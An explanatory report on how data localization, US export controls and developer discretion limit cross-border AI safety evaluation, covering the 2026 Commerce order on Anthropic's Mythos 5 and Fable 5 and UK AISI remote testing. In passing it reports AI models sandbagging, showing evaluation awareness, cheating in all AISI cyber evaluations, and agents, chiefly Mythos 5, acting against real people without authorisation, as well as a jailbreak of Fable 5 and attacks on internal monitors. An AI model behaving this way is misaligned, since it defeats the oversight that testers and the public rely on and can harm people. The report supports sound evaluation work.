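# Data localization and the feasibility of international AI safety evaluation

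## What an evaluation must move across a border

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, in matters where a bad answer could hurt people. Testers might check whether a model can write working attack software, or whether it deceives the people who supervise it. Developers test their own models, and so do outside bodies, including the AI safety or security institutes (AISIs) that governments have set up for this work. Most of the strongest models come from companies in the United States and China, so an institute anywhere else has to test across a border. Several kinds of law can hinder this. The best known is data localization, which requires a company to store or process data in a given country, or lets it send data abroad only on conditions.

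In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, it had less than a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a closed-weight model, which means that Anthropic keeps its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Together with the architecture and the code to run them, the weights are the working model, and anyone with a copy can run it, alter it or pass it on. A foreign institute that wants to test such a model still has to get something across the border, in one direction or the other. There are five things it might be:

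1. the weights, if the institute is to run the model on its own machines;
2. access to the running model, usually through an API, an interface over which one computer sends requests to another and receives the answers;
3. the test questions, with any files or programs the model needs to attempt them;
4. the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did, and the results that testers calculate from them;
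5. people, whether testers who travel to the developer or foreign nationals who already work there.

### What each kind of test needs

In a black-box test, the institute sends inputs to the model over an API and reads the outputs, without seeing the model's inner workings. The inputs and outputs cross the border, while the weights and the testers stay where they are. Such a test can reveal a lot, especially if the developer gives access to a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, because a failure to answer then suggests a lack of ability. But testing can't cover every possible input, and Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

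White-box access also lets the tester read and alter the model's activations, the values it computes as it handles an input. The tester can use gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the output, and can retrain the model toward a chosen goal to see what abilities this brings out. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or retraining on the tester's own data.

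A white-box test from abroad does not have to move the model's weights across the border, even though *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts the weights and architecture as part of white-box access. The developer can give foreign testers deeper access through an API that runs their analyses on its own servers, or it can invite them to travel and work on site. Another option is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer meant to hide its contents even from the machine's operator, but that computer also has to be located in some country.

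Access to a model can reveal information about its weights. A tester can work out some details of a model's size and architecture from next-word probabilities, and activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the weights. A government that restricts the export of weights but not access to the model has to decide how much of this leakage it will tolerate.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, avoid most of this difficulty. An institute can run a copy on its own computers and inspect it as closely as it likes, without sending questions or transcripts abroad. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall weights after release. A test on the published copy therefore comes too late to affect the decision to publish, and an institute that wants to test the model beforehand still faces the problem of moving material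 across a border. The same report put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks, as of February 2026. Even that lead means the newest capabilities tend to appear in models that a foreign institute cannot download.

### Why evaluators hide their questions

When an institute queries a model on the developer's servers, the questions normally arrive there in readable form. A developer that keeps them could later train on them, on purpose or by accident, which researchers call benchmark contamination. The model's score would then overstate its ability.

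SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems drawn from public code repositories, shows how widely test questions can end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Models trained on the problems were also more likely to solve them. Those problems had been public from the start. An institute's private questions are safer, but only while they stay private, and replacing them takes experts' time.

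Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is if the questions test for dangerous knowledge. If they test whether the model refuses harmful requests, contamination makes it look safer than it is, which is the worse mistake for a safety institute.

Transcripts need protection for a different reason. A detailed record of a dangerous-capability test may contain information about specific pathogens or weak points in the model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers redact details that are not essential to the result, or show the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security. Either precaution makes the results harder for readers to check.

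### The rules that apply

Definitions of data localization differ in scope. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), an OECD paper, counts only explicit requirements to store or process data domestically, and identifies 96 such measures in 40 countries by early 2023. Other writers include any rule that burdens a transfer abroad. The broader definition is more useful here because either a ban or a missing permit can stop an evaluation.

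Australia's law on electronic health records is a fairly mild example of data localization. The records must stay in Australia, but patients and registered healthcare providers can open them from overseas, and the system's operator may process information abroad if the information doesn't identify anyone. A foreign institute that wanted to test a medical model on those records would not qualify for any of these exceptions.

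Strict localization forbids the transfer. *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) calls this "hard" localization and distinguishes it from softer rules, such as those that require a local copy but let the data leave the country freely. More than two thirds of the measures in the OECD count combine local storage with a ban on transfers. The share is 91% outside the OECD and 35% within it.

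Under a conditional-transfer regime, data may leave the country once the sender has met certain conditions. The European Union lets personal data go to countries whose protection it has found adequate, and elsewhere under safeguards such as approved contract clauses. Vietnam's Law on Data, in force since July 2025, is among the stricter of these regimes. Companies need government approval to export "core data" and must file an impact assessment for "important data". Freshfields' *Rising risks and shifting rules for international data transfers* counts 69 listed types across the two classes, some as broad as unpublished data on organizations and citizens. A set of test questions could easily fall into such a category.

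Data rules can apply even to model weights. South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay, a Chinese payments company, to destroy AI models containing personal information unlawfully transferred to China, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows*.

Defenders of localization say it protects citizens' privacy, keeps records within reach of tax authorities, financial regulators and security services, and makes critical systems safer. Some governments also want to build up a domestic data industry. However, access does not necessarily require local storage. Denmark dropped its local-storage rule for company accounts in 2015 and now requires only that Danish authorities can access the records, wherever they are stored.

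The security argument also has critics. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo examined 14 controls in ISO 27002, a widely used set of security controls, and concluded that localizing personal data would harm 13 of them. They also mention limits on penetration testing, in which authorized testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, when the test involves data on another continent. AI safety evaluations closely resemble this kind of testing.

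An export control is a rule requiring a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. Its defenders say it protects national security by keeping these items from a rival's armed forces or intelligence services. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used this power to require a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the step was novel. A January 2025 US rule had covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. On that reading, a foreign institute could query an American model freely, and export controls might apply only if it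 received a copy of the weights.

The proposed Remote Access Security Act would change this by letting the department regulate remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The bill mainly targets Chinese and Russian use of advanced chips through the cloud, but it could also cover a foreign tester's API connection.

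Export controls can also apply when the person travels instead of the material. US law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Flying a British tester to California to look at controlled material therefore does not avoid the licence requirement.

A server-location mandate specifies the country where the machines that run a service, or hold its data, must be located. Russia adopted one for AI in July 2026. Federal Law No. 243-FZ, which sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) summarises, covers models with more than a billion parameters and creates two favoured categories, "sovereign" and "national". To qualify for either, a developer must process users' queries and store data in Russian data centres that belong to Russian companies. Other models stay legal,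 but the government may reserve some uses for sovereign or national ones. The developers' duties begin on 1 March 2027. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the law's explanatory note refers to technological independence, safety and an innovative economy, so the law has both security and industrial-policy motives.

*Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) compares Russia's AI law with its older localization rule for personal data. The older rule requires companies to collect Russian citizens' data in a database in Russia, regardless of who owns the building that houses it. The AI law covers any user's data, and the building's ownership matters. Neither requirement in itself stops a foreign institute from sending a query to a Russian model, but a Russian developer that set up a test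 copy on machines abroad might put its status at risk.

Some trade agreements forbid data localization mandates. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each country from making the use of local computing facilities a condition of doing business there.

Individual laws vary a good deal, so the table gives only the usual position.

| What crosses | Data localization | Export control | Server-location mandate |
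|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Seldom the target, but can apply if the model contains personal data | The main target | The copy that serves users stays in the country |
| Access to the running model | Applies if the tester can view protected data from abroad | Traditionally free in the US; the June 2026 order requires a licence | Queries can come from abroad, but local machines answer them |
| Test questions | Applies if they contain personal, health or other listed data | Applies if they contain controlled technology | Local machines process them |
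| Transcripts and results | As for test questions | As for test questions | The service's own records stay in the country |
| People | No limit on travel, but limits on the data they take home | Deemed-export rules apply | No limit on travel |

Two strict regimes are much harder to deal with than one. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo point out that if a single country bans sending data abroad, a company can move its security team there, since data may still come in. If two countries do so, no location works. The same holds for an evaluation. If only the developer's country is strict, the institute can send its questions and testers there. But if the questions contain patient records that may not leave the institute's own country, no single site can lawfully hold both the model and the questions.

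### Law, secrecy and will

Developers' decisions, as well as laws, limit what evaluators can access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third-party access to frontier systems depends on the developer's discretion and often amounts to a black-box API. When an institute asks for activations and does not get them, in many cases the developer has chosen not to share them and no law prevents it from doing so.

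Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Deep access could expose a model's design to competitors, and evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Repealing a localization law would not resolve these concerns. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, audit trails and on-site reading rooms can resolve most of them, since other industries already rely on these measures.

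A company that is legally and technically able to allow an evaluation may still prefer not to make the effort, or may offer only a few days because a longer test might delay a release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but some testers have had only five.

One way to tell these barriers apart is to ask what would remove them. The barrier is legal if removing it takes a licence or a new statute, secrecy if a contract or a better technique would be enough, and lack of will if the developer could agree now at little risk. Real cases are usually harder to classify. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo cite the argument that transfer rules can be so costly and uncertain that firms keep data at home without any ban, and a company that never wanted outside testers can give the same uncertainty as its reason for refusing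 them.

Timing also makes it hard to separate legal barriers from those set by developers. China's cyberspace regulator, for instance, has 45 days to assess a proposed transfer of data abroad. If a developer offers one week for testing and the permit takes six, the law and the developer's schedule together prevent the test, and changing either might be enough to allow it.

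## The 2026 US export order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court ruled on it. The order still matters for safety testing because Commerce treated access to a running model as an export and made no exception for foreign testers.

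### Eighteen days in June

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, issued the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

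Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic suspended access for all users. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic later reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious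 interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that Commerce had relied on its own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, although strong safeguards can still have a gap.

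On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 under the full restriction. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which lifted the licence requirement for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organizations at any time. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a source told Reuters more than 100 companies and institutions would get access. Anthropic described them as US organizations.

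The order ended on 30 June. Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also accepted three conditions, which Sobhan (2026) lists in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

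- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to meet these commitments, or if circumstances change.

### The letter and its legal basis

BIS usually controls exports through published lists, which number and describe types of items and state which destinations require a licence. With an is-informed letter, BIS instead tells one company privately that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a public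 rule. Kessler told the committee that these letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. An order can therefore take effect in one evening, while getting a licence can take much longer.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is part of the Export Administration Regulations and lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

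The military-intelligence provision fits the order poorly because it covers a defined set of countries, while Lutnick restricted everyone who was not American. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The government could answer that someone in a friendly country might pass access to a Chinese or Russian agency, but that risk would more easily justify checks on users in those countries than a ban on all of them.

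The emerging-technology ground for the order has a procedural problem. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process set out in section 4817(b)(2) of the same law. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard.

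### Whether a prompt and its reply are an export

US export law covers sending or taking an item out of the United States. It also covers a release to a foreign person inside the country, called a deemed export, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also includes organizations incorporated outside the United States.

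When a tester in London sends a prompt to a model on a server in Virginia, the prompt and the reply cross the border, but the weights stay in Virginia. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology. The exchange is an export only if the reply is itself a controlled item or the law counts use of the model as delivery of the model.

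If a British citizen on a work visa sends Fable 5 a prompt from an office in San Francisco, nothing leaves the country, so the government has to show a release. The regulations define a release as an inspection that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, or as a spoken or written exchange of it. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone does not reveal the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling a reply a release of the model is a considerable stretch, because a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

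The rules for ordinary software support the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. This exclusion helps the employee in San Francisco more than the tester in London, because sending object code abroad is still an export. The London tester has to rely on the fact that only the reply has left the United States.

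The department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 on remote use of software also favour the testers. They were still on the BIS website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown says industry relies on them widely. An agency can reverse such advice, but courts generally expect it to give reasons, and Lutnick's letter gave none.

The government's best argument is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, extract its models' capabilities this way. If enough replies can reproduce much of what a model can do, Commerce can argue that selling replies is close to handing over the model. The Harvard essay responds by citing the object-code rule. Object code doesn't count as a controlled release just because someone could laboriously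 reverse engineer it, so a reply shouldn't count as one just because someone could use it for distillation. This response is sound under the existing text, although distillation may well be a good reason for Congress to change that text. Distillation is also a poor reason to restrict testers in particular, since an evaluation normally needs far fewer replies.

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some individual replies are controlled "technology". The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and a reply might explain how to build attack software that is already controlled. The theory avoids the difficulty about release, since the user receives the reply. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and, as Mayer Brown points out, did not identify any controlled item for which they were necessary. The theory might support requiring a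 licence for certain kinds of output, but it would support banning all use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those outputs.

Anthropic might also have had a defence under section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts software that is already widely disseminated. The Harvard essay calls this defence plausible. However, the company would have had trouble arguing both that users never receive the model and that it had already disseminated the model to them.

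A prompt and its reply were probably not an export under the law as it stood in June. But a court might have deferred to the government on a national security question, and a developer facing criminal penalties is unlikely to take that risk for an outside tester.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

Weights are a much simpler case because anyone who receives a copy has the technology itself. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which added weights to the control list under the number 4E091. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used. It excluded open-weight models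 and closed models trained with less computing power than would be needed to match the best open model.

The rule was fairly generous to allies. Organizations headquartered in the United States or 18 listed partners, including Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, could receive controlled weights without a licence if they stored them under specified security measures. The rule also exempted their permanent regular employees from the deemed-export controls on weights. For organizations from other countries, BIS would presume denial. A British institute could probably have held a copy of an American model's weights under this rule, but in June 2026 it needed a licence to query the model.

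Sources differ on when, and whether, the rule was rescinded. Commerce announced the rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Rozenshtein dates it too early, writing that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office. The Harvard essay treats the rule as rescinded and cites the department's press release, while Just Security says only that Commerce announced it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown, writing more than a year later, refers to a policy of non-enforcement, and Reddie describes the entry for weights as "currently not enforced".

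To remove a published regulation, Commerce must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, not just issue a press release. None of these accounts cites such a notice. Most likely, Commerce announced a rescission but did not complete it, and the rule was still on the books but unenforced as of June 2026. If so, a developer that sends weights to a foreign institute is relying on Commerce not to enforce the rule, and would be wise to ask for written confirmation first.

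### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the federal government in the district court in Washington, D.C. Its developers' location was central to the case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The company asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*). It also argued that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which the government may not restrict under the main US sanctions statute. The export control rules do not contain that protection, so this second argument was probably weaker.

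Legion dropped the suit once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a 31 July notice from the law firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal. No judge decided whether access is an export, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

Congress could settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location, in a way that poses a serious national security risk. The definition covers purposeful, knowing, reckless and negligent use. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the bill's referral to the Senate Banking Committee as its last step. Senator David McCormick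 introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025, and WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it in the same committee.

Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks the power, since the House would have had little reason to legislate for a power the department already had. This is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The bill would let Commerce require licences for remote use of controlled items, but would not itself stop any evaluation. Commerce could then decide whether to exempt allied governments' testers.

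### What evaluators would need a licence for

The answer depends on what the government considers the controlled item. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities: the weights, any access to the running model, and particular dangerous outputs. The table shows how each would apply to a black-box test.

| Controlled item | Foreign institute queries the model from abroad | Foreign employee of a US evaluator queries it | US evaluator sends transcripts abroad |
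|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No licence | No licence, unless the employee can see the weights | No licence |
| Access to the model | Licence | Licence | Probably no licence |
| Dangerous outputs | Licence if replies contain controlled information | Licence if replies contain controlled information | Licence if transcripts contain controlled information |

Lutnick's letter restricted access to the models, so a foreign institute needed a licence to send even one prompt. This requirement applied to the UK's AI Security Institute, even though it had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

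American evaluators had a similar problem with their own staff. A testing company needed a licence before a British engineer on a work visa could use either model, but did not need one for a colleague with permanent residency. After 26 June, the exemption covered foreign employees only for Mythos 5, and only if their employer was on the annex list. Rozenshtein points out that restrictions on Anthropic's foreign staff could have kept away some of the researchers most able to fix the flaw that worried the government. Restrictions on outside testers could likewise have excluded people who tend to find such flaws.

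A foreign institute could ask American colleagues to run its questions and send back the results. If the order controls access to the model, this is probably lawful because no foreign person uses the model, though the institute would have to reveal its questions and could not adapt them during the test. If the order controls outputs, the arrangement fails for the most important tests, because the government would want to control a transcript of a model writing a working exploit.

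The straightforward solution would be to apply for a licence. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic would have had to do this through BIS's online portal. Other departments review such applications, and even a quick review could take longer than the test, since testing periods can be as short as five days. A standing licence for named institutes would suit this work much better than a separate application for each model.

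A future order may also be easier for a developer to follow. HSF Kramer notes that during the episode Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need similar controls. Because Anthropic had no nationality checks in June, the order cut off its American customers too, which gave both sides a strong reason to settle quickly. A developer that can screen out foreigners could keep serving Americans while foreign testers wait. An order would then do less commercial damage and might last longer.

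The government can also influence access without an export order. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers show certain models to US agencies for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. That month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. S&P Global reports that when a House member asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that developers had now learned that BIS could restrict a model's distribution if they stayed outside this arrangement. On 30 June, after the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when its international partners could have Mythos 5.

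## British testing of American models by remote access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) normally tests closed American models over the internet, while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Developers allow this voluntarily. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. By mid-October the White House had changed its mind. Data localization laws played no part in either decision.

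### How a remote test works

AISI runs the test software on its own side of the connection. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's framework, Inspect, is open source and that several other national institutes use it.

To test whether a model can break into a company network, for example, the software sends the model a description of the task. The model replies with a command, such as one that lists the computers on the network. The software runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated set of machines that should contain any damage, and sends back the result. This continues until the model succeeds, gives up or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

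The model therefore runs on the developer's servers but takes its actions on AISI's. The developer keeps the model's weights but has to trust AISI's sandbox. AISI has to trust the developer about which model is answering, because a tester cannot confirm through an ordinary API that the version under test is the one that will go on sale.

Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. A developer that sets a low usage limit can make its model look less capable than it is, even if it grants everything else the testers ask for.

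### What each kind of access can reveal

In May 2026, RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published a framework for outside testing, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). It uses the usual division into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but counts a limited view of activations as grey-box, along with logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates next-word probabilities. Its white-box category covers the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. Other writers treat activations as white-box access, so an agreement that promises "grey-box access" should spell out what that includes.

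By these definitions, most of AISI's published tests of American models look like black-box tests. But AISI gets much more than an ordinary customer, so its tests may be very different from those of another evaluator with black-box access. In November 2025 it reported on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled. AISI has also attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems, which an outsider could hardly do without the companies' help.

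| What the tester gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public version | How the product behaves and whether users can get round its safeguards | Abilities that refusals hide, and any flaw in time to fix it before release |
| A pre-release version | Flaws that the developer can still fix | The effect of later changes |
| A version with safeguards disabled | What the model could do for someone who defeated the safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to defeat |
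| Information about safeguards | Weak points that trial and error might take much longer to find | Problems in the model itself |
| Activations or weights | Possible signs that the model is hiding an ability | Problems that nobody yet knows how to recognise inside a model |

A test by SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, shows how much results can depend on which version of a model is tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes access to three versions of OpenAI's November flagship: one with all its production safeguards, one without the classifiers that screen for biological misuse, and a "railfree" one that also lacked the model's own safeguards. With production safeguards on, the model refused every request in a test of whether it would help people evade biosecurity screening. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused.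 SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every time. A tester with only the production version would have seen it refuse every request both before and after the update, and would not have known that the classifiers were initially responsible for nearly all the refusals.

AISI's own tests of the same model used a version without cyber safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness and a design that specialists had reviewed for security. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model broke into the network in all 12 runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. The public version might well have refused the task,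 and AISI would have learned little from the refusal. However, AISI notes that the results do not show how the model performs with its safeguards on.

Removing safeguards does not solve every problem with black-box testing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, meaning that it more often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. Such a model may behave better than usual or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A tester who sees only the outputs will struggle to distinguish sandbagging from a real lack of ability. AISI has run an exercise comparing ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and access to activations might some day settle such cases.

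Cheating is easier to catch remotely because a tester can discover much of it by reading the transcripts, which a remote test provides. AISI found in July 2026 that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Assurance for the public and risk for the developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit supports. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly reach conclusions about one system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-3, auditors would rely on even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

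A remote test of a single model fits AAL-1. AISI's work on companies' internal monitors goes some way towards AAL-2, because it covers how a company supervises its systems as well as how one model behaves. But AISI still relies on the developer to say which model it is testing, so it could not rule out deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that all frontier developers start at AAL-1 and that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon. AISI tests those leading companies, so its remote testing probably falls short of the level recommended for them. The scheme mainly concerns private auditors, but the same reasoning applies to a government institute.

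Developers have a different worry, which is what might go wrong when they let outsiders in. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks:

1. model theft;
2. capability reconstruction, or using access to rebuild what the model can do;
3. model manipulation;
4. jailbreaks and other ways past the safeguards;
5. accidental exposure of sensitive material;
6. credential compromise, such as a stolen password;
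7. access persistence, when a tester's access outlasts the test.

Their "Access–Risk Matrix" rates the severity of each of these risks for six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure. They also propose controls, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each. The controls follow principles familiar from other security work, such as granting access for a limited time and giving testers no more than they need. For a test over an API, a stolen password is probably a bigger worry than theft of the weights, particularly if the password gives access to a version with no safeguards.

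The framework draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in how strict such controls become. Hurel and colleagues limited the framework to evaluation companies and independent researchers, leaving out government regulators. AISI is not a regulator, but as a state body it falls outside both groups they studied. The seven risks are all risks to the developer or the public, whereas AISI's biggest difficulty in 2026 was a risk to the evaluator, that of having its access taken away.

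### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1

In April, AISI published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It found significant improvement on multi-step simulated cyberattacks and continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are shorter exercises where the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Soon afterwards, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulations.

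The US export order took effect in June, soon after AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, and made no exception for foreign testers. It is unclear from AISI's published work whether the institute could use Mythos 5 during the 18 days the order lasted. It had access to the model by 28 July, when Anthropic was still offering it only to selected partners. That day, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people without authorisation. It later identified Mythos 5 as responsible for the most serious case (AISI, 2026).

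Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. American organisations did vet the model. The Financial Times first reported the story, and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it prompted fears of growing protectionism among US developers.

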